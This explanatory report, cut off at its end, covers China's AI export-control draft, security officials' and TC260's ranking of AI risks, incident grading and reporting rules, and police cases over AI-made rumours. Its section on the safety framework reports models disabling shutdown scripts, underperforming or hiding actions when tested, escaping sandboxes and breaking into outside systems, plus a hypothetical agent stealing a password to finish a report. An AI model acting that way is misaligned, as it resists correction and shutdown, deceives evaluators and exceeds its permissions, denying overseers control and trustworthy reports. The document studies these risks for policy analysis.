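On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

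Under these draft rules, a Chinese company could sell customers in Brazil access to a restricted model that runs on servers in China. It would need permission to install the same model in a Brazilian data centre, where the company would have less control over who could copy it.

The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. If so, the controls also have a safety purpose, because a government that tracks where its most powerful models run is more likely to stop people from using them for cyberattacks. The exemptions suggest that commercial interests still strongly influence the policy. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that the proposal already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

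Both cases partly support Zeng's warning about an inward turn. Blocking a sale to a foreign buyer makes Chinese AI companies less attractive to investors who hope to sell them abroad. But the export draft leaves open the main ways Chinese models reach foreign users, and the policy on agents pushes companies to find customers at home. The evidence for political priority is stronger than the evidence for new funding. The restrictions limit what models may tell the public and who may own the technology or take it abroad far more than they limit how quickly Chinese companies may develop it.

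## Which AI dangers do Chinese security officials and regulators put first?

In an essay published on 13 September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, puts political security first and lists AI-made political rumours ahead of cyberattacks, espionage and military AI. In the third version of China's AI safety framework, published the next day, regulators pay more attention to AI systems that misbehave without an enemy's involvement, especially AI agents that people can no longer control.

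### Chen Yixin's six risks

Caixin reports that Chen's essay appeared in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It begins with the benefits of AI. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI a strategic technology, with innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement". Chen then sets out six risks, in this order:

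1. AI affects political security. Hostile forces and people with "ulterior motives" use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up antagonism.
2. AI transforms cyberattack and defence. Some countries and organizations can now find software flaws in bulk and combine them into attacks on China's critical infrastructure.
3. AI increases the theft and leaking of secrets. Foreign intelligence agencies use it to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information.
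4. Monopolies make technological development more unequal. Certain countries use export controls, industry standards and closed-source products to hold others back.
5. AI disrupts the governance of society. Opaque algorithms can amplify prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility, and the law lags behind.
6. AI changes warfare. The side whose algorithms see, judge and strike more precisely gains the initiative.

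The order of dangers follows the doctrine, which puts political security first. Chen reports that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and that models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. These figures show how many people hostile propaganda might reach, but don't measure how much of it exists.

For the second risk, Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a jump in cyber capability. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and did not discuss AI in China's own offensive cyber operations.

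People inside China can use such tools too. Days before the essay, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for software flaws. According to Martin, Anthropic said the group had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and that two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Chen's account of "some countries and organizations" hardly covers attackers like these students.

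Some of the leaks under the third risk start with a careless user or a badly designed product, although a foreign spy might benefit from them. Chen blames Chinese users who enter sensitive information into foreign AI products, and "structural" problems in open-source agent tools such as "Lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw. Outsiders could take over the user's device through such a tool, or the tool could expose private data.

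The fourth risk on Chen's list is that other countries' technology controls could leave China with too little AI. Chen puts the reason those countries give, "safeguarding national security", in quotation marks. Xi Jinping had made the same complaint in July 2026, when, according to Xinhua, he urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI. Zeng had identified the danger of having too little AI as a central theme of Beijing's security language about the technology.

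The sixth risk could also give military planners a reason to adopt AI faster. Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI helped to combine intelligence and identify targets, and concludes that AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

Chen proposes mostly administrative measures. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, and faster work on specific laws. Chen also wants more research on chips and basic software, which would reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

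### How the safety framework sorts risks

The other document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards. According to the official release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted the framework under CAC guidance with research institutes, companies and one of the CAC's technical centres.

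TC260 divides AI risks into three classes according to where they come from.

| Class | Source of the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and their supply | False statements, biased training data, faulty chips |
| Application | Mistaken, excessive or malicious use of AI | Agents with too many permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
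| Secondary | AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | Disruption of social structures, possible escape from human control |

Suppose a warehouse robot injures a worker. If its vision model misclassified the worker as a box, the cause was an inherent weakness. Letting the robot work among people without a barrier is an application risk. If robots like it put half the town out of work, that is a secondary risk.

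The order of the classes is not a ranking. False statements come first among the inherent risks, but TC260 does not call them the gravest danger, and it covers how to grade risks separately in an annex. Its five principles are a better guide to its priorities. In the last, it singles out agents whose behaviour escapes control as a "prominent" risk. In the introduction to the principles, however, it makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority", with preventing risks as the starting point and aim of the work.

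### Models that deceive testers

Under inherent risks, TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorization, and bypass security controls. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse users' instructions.

The committee supports this with three kinds of behaviour from industry reports. Some models told to shut down have altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others have recognized that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed their actions to get a more favourable result. Models have also exploited flaws in a test environment to improve their scores, escaped from it, and broken into real systems outside.

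TC260's warning describes behaviour without naming a model or company, so it covers both Chinese and foreign models. Its third example resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also got around a sandbox, or isolated test environment, run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

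Deception is a particular problem for Chinese regulators because they rely heavily on testing. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster CCTV, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says that companies evaluate their own systems, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. A model that hides its ability to write malware whenever it detects a test could pass all three assessments. TC260 writes that such behaviour challenges both the effectiveness of safety evaluations and people's ability to interrupt a system.

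### Agents that attack without instructions

TC260 gives agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots, their own headings in the application class. An agent may receive too much access, misunderstand its task, use a tool that someone has tampered with, or store false information in its memory and act on it later. Some of these problems need an attacker, but others can result from poor design.

A third heading covers AI's effect on cybersecurity, and two of its three risks overlap with Chen's. AI lets unskilled people launch complex attacks with plain-language instructions, and it makes defences that look for known attack patterns less effective. TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may form an intention to attack, carry out the attack by itself and, in severe cases, cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning.

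For example, a company might ask an AI agent to finish a sales report by evening. The agent finds that a supplier's database holds the missing figures, guesses the password and copies the data, though nobody told it to break in. Under the wording of the Counter-Espionage Law described earlier, this would not count as a cyberattack by spies, because no spy organization ordered or funded it.

TC260 also explains how an error in a model's reasoning can turn into a real attack. This happens when an agent has permission to use the network, run programs and change files, but the limits on its behaviour, the isolation of its environment and live monitoring are all too weak. Developers can therefore reduce the danger by restricting access, even if they can't make the model fully reliable.

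### What the three versions say about loss of control

Each version of the framework has treated loss of control differently. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The first version dates from 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a translation by SESEC, a European standards project in China.

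| Version | Loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing such things; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0 (2026) | Models already deceive testers and escape test environments; AI progress shows signs of speeding itself up |

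In version 1.0, TC260 treated loss of control as a possibility it could not rule out. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on version 2.0, published on the CAC's website, tied the new principle to risks to human survival and referred to AI "breaking loose".

Version 3.0 adds evidence from current systems. A model doesn't have to be self-aware to disable a shutdown script, so regulators can now study part of the problem without settling what future AI will be like. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng attributes the change of emphasis to advances in AI. Large models once mainly answered questions, but agents now carry out tasks, and their actions online can have physical consequences.

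In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 also writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend because models and algorithms can improve themselves. An AI system may help engineers build a better one, which then speeds up the next round of work. The committee asks whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control, and says only that the question calls for vigilance.

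Thorbecke (2026) cites this warning in the column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* and argues that the United States and China should slow their AI race. TC260's principles instead keep development as the first priority, though they also call for shared international norms on catastrophic AI risks.

In the new version, TC260's fifth principle, on loss of control, also repeats almost word for word the passages Xinhua quoted from Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control" and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Loss of control is therefore a concern of the political leadership as well as technical specialists. Xi's speech makes the subject politically safe for officials to work on, though it doesn't oblige any agency to take a particular measure.

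### An enemy's tool or a failing system?

Chen mainly describes AI as a tool that hostile people or states use against China. TC260 describes that danger too, but also treats the AI system itself as a possible cause of harm.

| Subject | Chen's essay | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Some countries and organizations can attack faster and more cheaply | Attackers gain new abilities, and agents may attack without instructions |
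| Data leaks | Foreign spies, careless users and flawed agent tools | Attackers, poor data handling and models that reveal what they learned in training |
| Foreign controls | Some countries use their technological lead to restrict others | Foreign states may cut off chips, software, tools and services |
| Open and closed models | Closed ecosystems restrict access; open-source agent tools have flaws | Outsiders can't easily audit closed models; users can remove the safeguards of open ones |
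| Loss of control | Not one of the six risks | A principle of governance and part of several listed risks |

Security officials and regulators differ only in emphasis. Chen's fifth risk, the disruption of social governance, can arise without an enemy, and so can the flaws in the Lobster tools. TC260 also repeatedly considers attackers, who might poison training data, plant hidden instructions or steal an agent's credentials.

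The two texts are most alike on foreign technology controls. TC260 accuses "individual countries" of "maliciously" blocking the global AI supply chain, and lists this among inherent risks, alongside faulty chips and software bugs. Grouping a foreign government's deliberate act with technical faults is odd but makes practical sense. For example, if a foreign supplier withdraws the software that a Chinese hospital's diagnostic system runs on, the system may stop working just as it would after a serious bug.

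Much of the difference probably comes from the two bodies' jobs, since the Ministry of State Security catches spies and TC260 writes standards for engineers. Chen published in the CAC's magazine, and both texts call for monitoring and early warning. Neither text suggests an open dispute between the ministry and the regulators.

Even so, the difference could affect how an investigation begins. If an AI agent broke into a power company's control system through a previously unknown flaw, an investigator who thinks in Chen's terms would first look for a foreign state, since the attack fits the minister's description of automated hacking. One who starts from TC260's list would also check whether one of the company's own agents had too much access and had exceeded its task. The early evidence might fit both explanations, and an investigator who chose the wrong one could lose time.

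### How much authority does each text have?

Neither text is law, so a regulator can't fine a company merely for ignoring one of TC260's recommendations. Martin describes the framework as guidance and points out that China separately requires public AI services to pass security reviews and register before launch.

The framework can still influence how regulators apply binding rules. In the Chinese version of the interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares the framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. If an agent damaged a customer's network, for instance, the CAC would need the Cybersecurity Law or another statute to punish the provider. But officials could cite the framework to argue that the danger was well known and that the provider should have limited the agent's access.

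Some of the same concerns already appear in government policy. The May 2026 policy on agents also lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Straits Times reports that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents.

Regulators are less well prepared to check whether developers have done so. 央视新闻 quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, as saying that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards in models. Until such tests exist, parts of the framework will be hard to enforce.

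Chen's essay gives companies even less specific direction. A minister's signed article creates no legal duties, and most of Chen's proposals would need action by other agencies or the legislature. The essay matters because Chen heads a ministry that can investigate and detain people. It is good evidence of what the ministry's leaders worry about, but not of how officers would handle a particular AI failure.

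Chen's priorities have the stronger backing on political security because the doctrine's ranking binds the whole Party and TC260 can't change it with a technical standard.

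## How is an AI incident graded, reported and assigned to an agency?

China grades AI incidents mainly on a four-level scale taken from cybersecurity. Companies must report incidents at the second-lowest level or above, usually within four hours. Provincial leaders take command of incidents at the top two levels, and the central leadership steps in at the highest. The national emergency plan does not assign AI incidents to a specific ministry, so each case goes to the ministry that handles the type of harm involved, such as a data leak, an illness or a protest.

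From lowest to highest, the grades are general, significant, major and especially major, though translations vary.

### The emergency guide for generative AI

In September 2025 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued a guide to emergencies in generative AI services. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, the guide is meant for providers and the government departments that respond to incidents.

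The guide has ten categories of incident, which TC260 took from a general cybersecurity standard, GB/T 20986-2023. They are malicious programs, cyberattacks, data security, information content, equipment failures, operating violations, security hazards, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and "other". LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) lists information content, data security and cyberattacks as examples from the guide. An AI agent leaking a customer's files would be a data security incident, and a chatbot producing banned political text would be an information content incident.

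MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that an incident's severity depends on the importance of the affected service and data, the business loss and the harm to society. These criteria leave a lot to judgement. Under the draft guidelines, a tampered model or harmful content that disrupts public safety could be a Grade 1 incident, the most severe, according to Werner's *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (2024).

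Providers should report incidents of Level 3 and above immediately, and the lowest level through routine channels. Before an incident, they should set up a response team, run drills and maintain keyword libraries (lists of terms for filtering content). Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, add that TC260 recommends automatic monitoring of user inputs and model outputs. After an alert, staff assess it, activate a plan, investigate, fix the fault, test the service and then review their response.

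The consultancy Trivium China called the guide a "content control standard" in the headline of *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025). The keyword libraries support that description, but the guide also covers tampered models, hidden backdoors and cyberattacks that use AI.

The guide did not immediately standardize what companies do. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated research institute, reported that the industry still had no agreed process for finding, reporting, assessing and fixing AI risks. Some risks kept spreading because companies assessed them late or did not fully fix them. China is nonetheless promoting similar rules abroad. The *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) lists China's industry ministry as a source of draft guidelines for the International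 Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

### Grading a system before it fails

The annex on grading in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers risks, not incidents. In version 3.0, the grade depends on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. The higher the risk, the stronger the precautions should be.

For example, a model that suggests restaurant menus would be low risk. The same model would be much riskier if a thousand hospitals used it to recommend drug doses, even if it had never made a mistake. If it then gave one patient a slightly wrong dose, the incident could still be minor. The risk grade therefore helps a regulator decide how closely to watch a system, but the harm determines how serious an incident is.

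The method for grading risk is fairly new. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC said that version 2.0 of the framework was "exploring" ways to do this.

### When must a company report?

The CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. Like the Cybersecurity Law, they apply to almost any organization that runs a network or provides services through one. They cover both accidents and attacks that harm networks, information systems, data or business applications.

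An annex gives thresholds for each grade, and an incident normally has to meet only one of them to receive that grade. AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) lists the main thresholds. A prefecture is the level of government between a province and a county, often a large city and its surroundings.

| Effect | Significant | Major | Especially major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure fails completely | Over 10 minutes | Over 1 hour | Over 6 hours |
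| Its main functions are disrupted | Over 30 minutes | Over 3 hours | 24 hours or more |
| Share of the population affected | Over 30% of a prefecture | Over 50% of a prefecture | Over 50% of a province |
| People who lose essential services | Over 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 10 million |
| People whose personal information leaks | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | 100 million or more |
| Direct economic loss | Over 5 million yuan | Over 20 million yuan | Over 100 million yuan |
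| Harmful content spreads from official or key news sites | 1,000 reposts or 10,000 views | 10,000 reposts or 100,000 views | 100,000 reposts or 1 million views |

Anything smaller is a general incident. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* concludes that companies don't have to report these. AnJie Broad, another law firm, is more cautious because the rules don't explicitly exempt them, although the official reporting website offers only the top three grades.

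The deadline for reporting an incident depends on who runs the system. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their sector's regulator and the police. Central state bodies have two hours to tell their own cyberspace office. Everyone else has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office.

If the incident is major or worse, the sector regulator then has half an hour to inform the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, and a provincial office has one hour to inform the CAC, according to *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, China Law Library's English translation of the rules. News of a major failure should therefore reach Beijing within five hours of its discovery at an ordinary company, and within an hour and a half in critical infrastructure.

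The company makes the first judgement about the grade. Its first report must describe the incident, the harm and the measures taken, but the cause can come later if it is still unknown. The full report should include leads on possible attackers and the path they took. Within 30 days of closing the case, the company must submit a final report on causes, responsibility and lessons.

Companies have a reason to choose a low grade, since a general incident attracts less attention. The CAC tries to counter this with heavier penalties for late or false reports that lead to serious harm. According to Zhong Lun, a breach that also violates the Personal Information Protection Law could cost up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of annual turnover. Companies that took sensible precautions, followed their emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty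 or none.

### The industry ministry's plan for data incidents

An AI failure at a carmaker or telecom operator may also come under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's emergency plan for data security incidents, in force since November 2024. The plan applies when someone alters, destroys, leaks or illegally obtains or uses data in industry, telecommunications or radio.

The ministry specifies who handles each grade of incident. The company deals with a general incident itself, the local regulator directs the response to a significant one, and a working group in the ministry takes over for a major one. For an especially major incident, either a national coordination body or the ministry's leadership group must approve the top level of response.

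The ministry's deadlines are shorter than the CAC's. Companies must report significant incidents immediately. If local regulators think an incident is major, they have 10 minutes to telephone the ministry's working group and 30 minutes to report in writing. The working group passes major cases to the office of the national data security coordination mechanism. Article 5 of the Data Security Law makes the central national security leadership responsible for setting up that mechanism, so reports of major data incidents have a direct path to the top of the security system.

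The ministry's financial thresholds are much higher than the CAC's. A loss of 30 million yuan makes an incident major under the CAC's rules but only general under the ministry's plan, where the significant grade starts at 50 million. A company covered by both must follow both, so it might have to report to the CAC's provincial office an incident that its industry regulator would let it handle alone.

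### Who takes command?

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new national emergency plan in February 2025. AI appears only once in the full text printed by Zhengzhou Daily (2025), in a long list of things officials should monitor. The list includes earthquakes and infectious diseases, but also plant pests and unusual movements in financial markets. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that AI appears alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, but the list is too broad to support that reading. TC260's framework, with its warnings about loss of control, is better evidence that officials worry about catastrophe.

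The plan uses the same four classes of emergency as the Emergency Response Law, and AI incidents have no class of their own. It classes cybersecurity, data and information security incidents as accidents, along with factory explosions, fires and nuclear accidents.

The effects of an AI failure therefore determine which ministry coordinates the response:

- The Party's cyberspace office, which is the CAC under another name, handles cybersecurity, data and information security incidents.
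- The Ministry of Emergency Management handles industrial accidents, such as a factory robot that crushes a worker.
- The National Health Commission handles health emergencies.
- The Ministry of Public Security handles major "social security incidents", which include crime, terrorism and protests.

The Ministry of State Security is not on the plan's list, though it can still investigate on its own.

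An incident's grade determines which level of government directs the response. County leaders normally take charge of general incidents, city leaders of significant ones and provincial leaders of anything higher. The central leadership decides how to respond to especially major emergencies and can create a national command centre.

Two rules can require officials to do more than an incident's grade calls for. They must immediately report any incident that may become major or especially major, whatever its current grade. They must also "decisively" raise the level of response to extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. An AI agent that had begun copying itself onto other companies' servers could meet both conditions before causing any financial loss.

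### National security and public opinion in the criteria

The CAC's thresholds refer to national security mainly in relation to data. If important data leaks, the grade depends on how seriously the leak threatens "national security and social stability", and the annex sets no numerical threshold for that threat. The criteria for each of the top three grades also end with a catch-all for other threats. In a 2023 draft of the grading annex, the catch-all for the highest grade covered threats to national security, social order, economic construction and the public interest. The industry ministry names the same four interests in its criteria for data incidents.

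The repost and view thresholds apply only when someone uses a Party, government or key news site to spread illegal or harmful content. The CAC's draft also covered online platforms, and required that someone had attacked and altered the site. An angry discussion about a company's faulty chatbot doesn't meet these conditions, however many people read it. The CAC can still decide for itself that harmful content has spread widely, even if the counts are low.

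Officials monitor public opinion during an incident whatever its grade. The industry ministry tells regulators to track a data incident's impact by watching public channels for reactions. Under the national plan, authorities should "guide" opinion by publishing accurate information quickly and correcting false or incomplete claims. They should normally hold a first press conference within 24 hours. If the response is national, the Party's Central Propaganda Department can help organize what the public hears.

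Content incidents may also follow a separate procedure. Cangxi County, in Sichuan province, excludes them from its 2023 cybersecurity emergency plan and leaves them to a special plan. If other places do the same, a chatbot that produces forbidden political statements would trigger a different procedure from one that crashes, even if the same software bug caused both failures.

### Which rules are binding?

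The CAC's reporting rules are binding, and Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) describes them as an implementing regulation. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) points out that the main reporting obligations are already in the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws, so the rules mostly add detail to them.

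Regulators can also enforce the industry ministry's plan within its sector by summoning or penalizing companies that don't follow it. The national emergency plan mainly binds Party and government officials, who can face punishment for failing to prepare.

TC260's emergency guide, like its AI Safety Governance Framework, is not binding. But the CAC based its mandatory grading annex on GB/T 20986-2023, the recommended standard behind the guide. The CAC could likewise base any compulsory rules for AI incidents on the guide itself.

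### An example: six hours of wrong medical advice

Suppose a private hospital group serves a prefecture of five million people. Patients describe their symptoms to its AI triage service, which rates how urgently they need care. At 8 a.m. a faulty update causes the service to recommend routine appointments to some people with signs of a stroke. The group notices and shuts the service down at 2 p.m. By then 40,000 people have used it, 500 have received wrong advice and two have died. The direct loss is two million yuan. No data has leaked, and the government hasn't designated the system as critical infrastructure.

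This is probably a cybersecurity incident even though the servers ran normally, because a software defect harmed a business application and the public. Its grade is only general, since the 40,000 users are well below the threshold of 100,000 people and the loss is below five million yuan. The two deaths do not affect the grade, because none of the thresholds in the table is based on deaths or injuries. The group would probably not have to report to the provincial cyberspace office.

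That result depends heavily on the details. If 120,000 people had used the service, officials could treat the failure as a disruption of medical care and grade it as significant. If the system were critical infrastructure, six hours of disruption to its main functions would make the incident major, and the group would have only one hour to report.

The incident would probably get a higher grade under TC260's voluntary guide, because a medical service is important and two deaths are a serious harm to society. The most likely category is information content, and Werner reports that the draft guide included a case of misleading medical information. At Level 3, the group should report immediately. It may also have to inform the health authorities, because medical institutions have additional reporting rules, according to Zhong Lun.

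The next day, the daughter of one of the dead patients posts a video that gets 200,000 shares and 30 million views. Both figures are far above the highest thresholds, but those apply only to harmful content on an official site, and the video is a true account on a social media platform. If nothing else has changed, this is still a general incident by the published numbers.

In practice, local officials would probably take further action. They could argue that the case threatens social stability and use one of the catch-all clauses to raise its grade. They could also leave the grade unchanged and report the case to their superiors as one that may become major. Reporting it is safer for them, because the national plan requires it and they don't have to prove that the case meets the threshold.

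If the public reaction forces the group to close its online booking system and 150,000 people can't get medical care, the incident becomes "significant". The group must then report to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, and city leaders would normally take command. If the closure affects more than a million people, the incident becomes "major". Provincial leaders then take over, and the provincial cyberspace office has an hour to inform the CAC in Beijing.

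A protest outside the hospital would make the case a social security incident for the police to handle, while the health authorities continued to investigate the deaths. The national plan leaves the grading of such incidents to separate rules, so the thresholds for users, losses and hours of disruption would no longer determine how serious the case was.

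## When does Beijing treat a domestic AI harm as a threat to stability?

Chinese officials are most likely to treat a domestic AI harm as a threat to stability when it could alarm or anger many people at once. Political content predicts their response to an incident less well, partly because developers have to filter most of it out beforehand. In the cases reported since 2023, police usually acted to protect public order, and no agency was reported to have cited the National Security Law. When an AI product broke down in public, transport and industry officials described it as a safety problem.

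Officials can show that they see a threat to stability by what they say, for example when they accuse someone of disturbing public order. They can also show it by doing something that the damage alone doesn't explain, such as halting a lawful business because people are angry about it. Actions like this are better evidence, because Chinese police use the language of public order even for petty offences.

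### Why small incidents worry officials

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described this worry in a 2023 article for the CAC's journal. "A small incident can become a whirlpool of public opinion," Chen wrote, according to a machine translation published by The Register. Chen added that some rumours can turn a minor matter into turmoil in real society.

Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* reports that Chen called online rumours the most prevalent hazard but thought the biggest hidden risk was an attack on critical infrastructure. Chen was speaking about the internet in general.

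Technical failures can also cause public anger. *Evolutionary Mechanisms and Governance Strategies for Secondary Social Risks* (2025), a Chinese study, examines the ride-hailing app Didi's outage in late 2023. AI didn't cause it, but an AI outage could develop in the same way. People may panic when a service stops and nobody explains why. If they still can't get what they need, their frustration can grow into a crisis of public opinion. As more people watch and recall earlier grievances, trust falls more widely. To calm panic, the study recommends openness, but it also recommends monitoring opinion and steering what the public discusses.

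Courts reason similarly about false information online. Li and Hallin's *Blurring Social Order With Public Sentiment* analysed 554 criminal judgments and found that courts justified convictions mainly on the grounds that public sentiment could disturb social order. The defendants were often people without institutional backing whose criticism might have attracted wide attention. Li and Hallin conclude that the ultimate aim was to protect officials and the regime. Their sample contains only criminal judgments about speech, so it is better evidence of how courts see rumours than of how regulators see a faulty product.

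### Rumours made with AI

In most of the published cases, people used AI to deceive others. The AI tool worked as its user intended, and the deception caused the harm.

#### The fake train crash

In May 2023 police in Gansu province said they had detained a man surnamed Hong over a fake news article that he had allegedly written with ChatGPT. The article falsely claimed that a train crash had killed nine construction workers. Hamilton (2023), in *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*, reports that 21 accounts owned by one media company spread the story. It had about 15,000 views by the time officials realized it was false.

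Police searched Hong's home and took "criminal coercive measures", their term for temporary limits on a suspect's freedom, which don't imply a conviction. Hong had used an American model that is not officially available in China, but police acted against the user.

The case was one of the first under China's rules on deepfakes, which had taken effect that January. The rules ban using AI to produce or spread fake news, as well as deepfakes that endanger national security, harm the nation's image or disturb "economic or social order". Police could therefore act against a false accident report without having to argue that it threatened the state.

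#### The buried boy

In January 2025 a 6.8-magnitude earthquake struck Dingri County in Tibet. Pictures of a buried boy circulated online with captions about the earthquake and attracted tens of thousands of shares, comments and likes. The cybersecurity department of the Ministry of Public Security saw signs of AI in the pictures and investigated, according to Newsgd's *Chinese netizen detained for fabricating link*.

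The person who made the pictures had posted them in a video two months earlier, saying they were AI-generated and not linking them to any earthquake. Someone in Qinghai province had falsely linked them to one. Local police put that person in administrative detention, which they can do without a trial.

The legal basis was Article 25 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which covers minor offences. Under the version then in force, people who intentionally disturbed public order by spreading rumours or false alarms faced five to ten days' detention and a possible fine of up to 500 yuan (about $70), or a lighter penalty in minor cases.

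The offence was the false caption. Newsgd reports no action against the person who made the pictures and labelled them honestly. Article 25 would also have applied if someone had put the same caption on an old photograph from another disaster.

#### Later cases

The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures and misuse, describes a case from January 2024. To attract views, a user surnamed Yang allegedly used AI to write a false report about a landslide in Yunnan that had killed eight people. Yang received an administrative penalty.

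Police pursued more such cases in 2026. The best available accounts are brief, AI-written summaries in the OECD's incident monitor, so their finer details are less reliable than those in the police reports on the earlier cases.

In March, police in Gansu and Henan acted against several people over fake war reports and disaster news, giving warnings, deleting posts and imposing administrative penalties, according to OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026). In July, the authorities detained four people and penalized 23 others over AI-made pictures and videos of floods. OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026) adds that the fakes caused panic and disrupted emergency work in several provinces.

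Another July case involved exam results rather than disasters. OECD's *AI-Generated Exam Rumor Leads to Public Misinformation and Detention in China* (2026) reports that the authorities detained a person who had used AI to mass-produce false stories about a student's results. The stories put nobody's life at risk, but the summary emphasizes public confusion and damage to trust in the education system.

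In April 2026, during a family quarrel, a man in Qinghai used AI to make a picture of himself attempting suicide in the Yellow River, to frighten his wife. According to OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026), police launched a full-scale search and later detained him. The summary cites wasted public resources and disruption of "social order", although the man had meant the picture only for his wife.

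### The study tablet that criticized Mao

In October 2023 a parent complained about a study tablet made by the Chinese AI company iFlytek. An essay on the tablet had called Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" for starting the Cultural Revolution, according to Reuters' *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*. Reuters could not verify the complaint, but a customer service representative said the company had dealt with the matter.

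The parent objected that the essay slandered great figures, distorted history and violated "mainstream values". *IFLYTEK suffered from "censorship" and lost 12 billion yuan in one day* (Tongzhou Old Cat, 2023) reports that iFlytek's customer service first replied that the essay had passed review. The company then removed it permanently. Its shares fell by 10 percent, erasing about 12 billion yuan (over $1.6 billion) of market value.

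Social media users accused the tablet of generating the essay. But iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said that a supplier had provided the essay for a trial, and that the company had punished the supplier and its own staff. By his account, the failure was in content review, and AI may not have written the essay. Liu said the company would use its large language model's review system to check the tablet's content.

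Neither account mentions action by the police or a regulator. Officials may have contacted iFlytek privately, and the company punished people so quickly that officials had less reason to step in publicly.

iFlytek had been the victim of a different AI story five months earlier. Its shares fell 4.26 percent after a screenshot of an apparently chatbot-written article went viral, according to Caixin's *Iflytek Stock Plunges After Chatbot Cries Foul* (2023). The article accused the company of violating users' privacy, without evidence. An iFlytek representative told SCMP that using language models to generate falsehoods was illegal and threatened legal action against whoever was responsible. The response that reached the press was therefore that of a company defending its reputation.

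### The robotaxi failure in Wuhan

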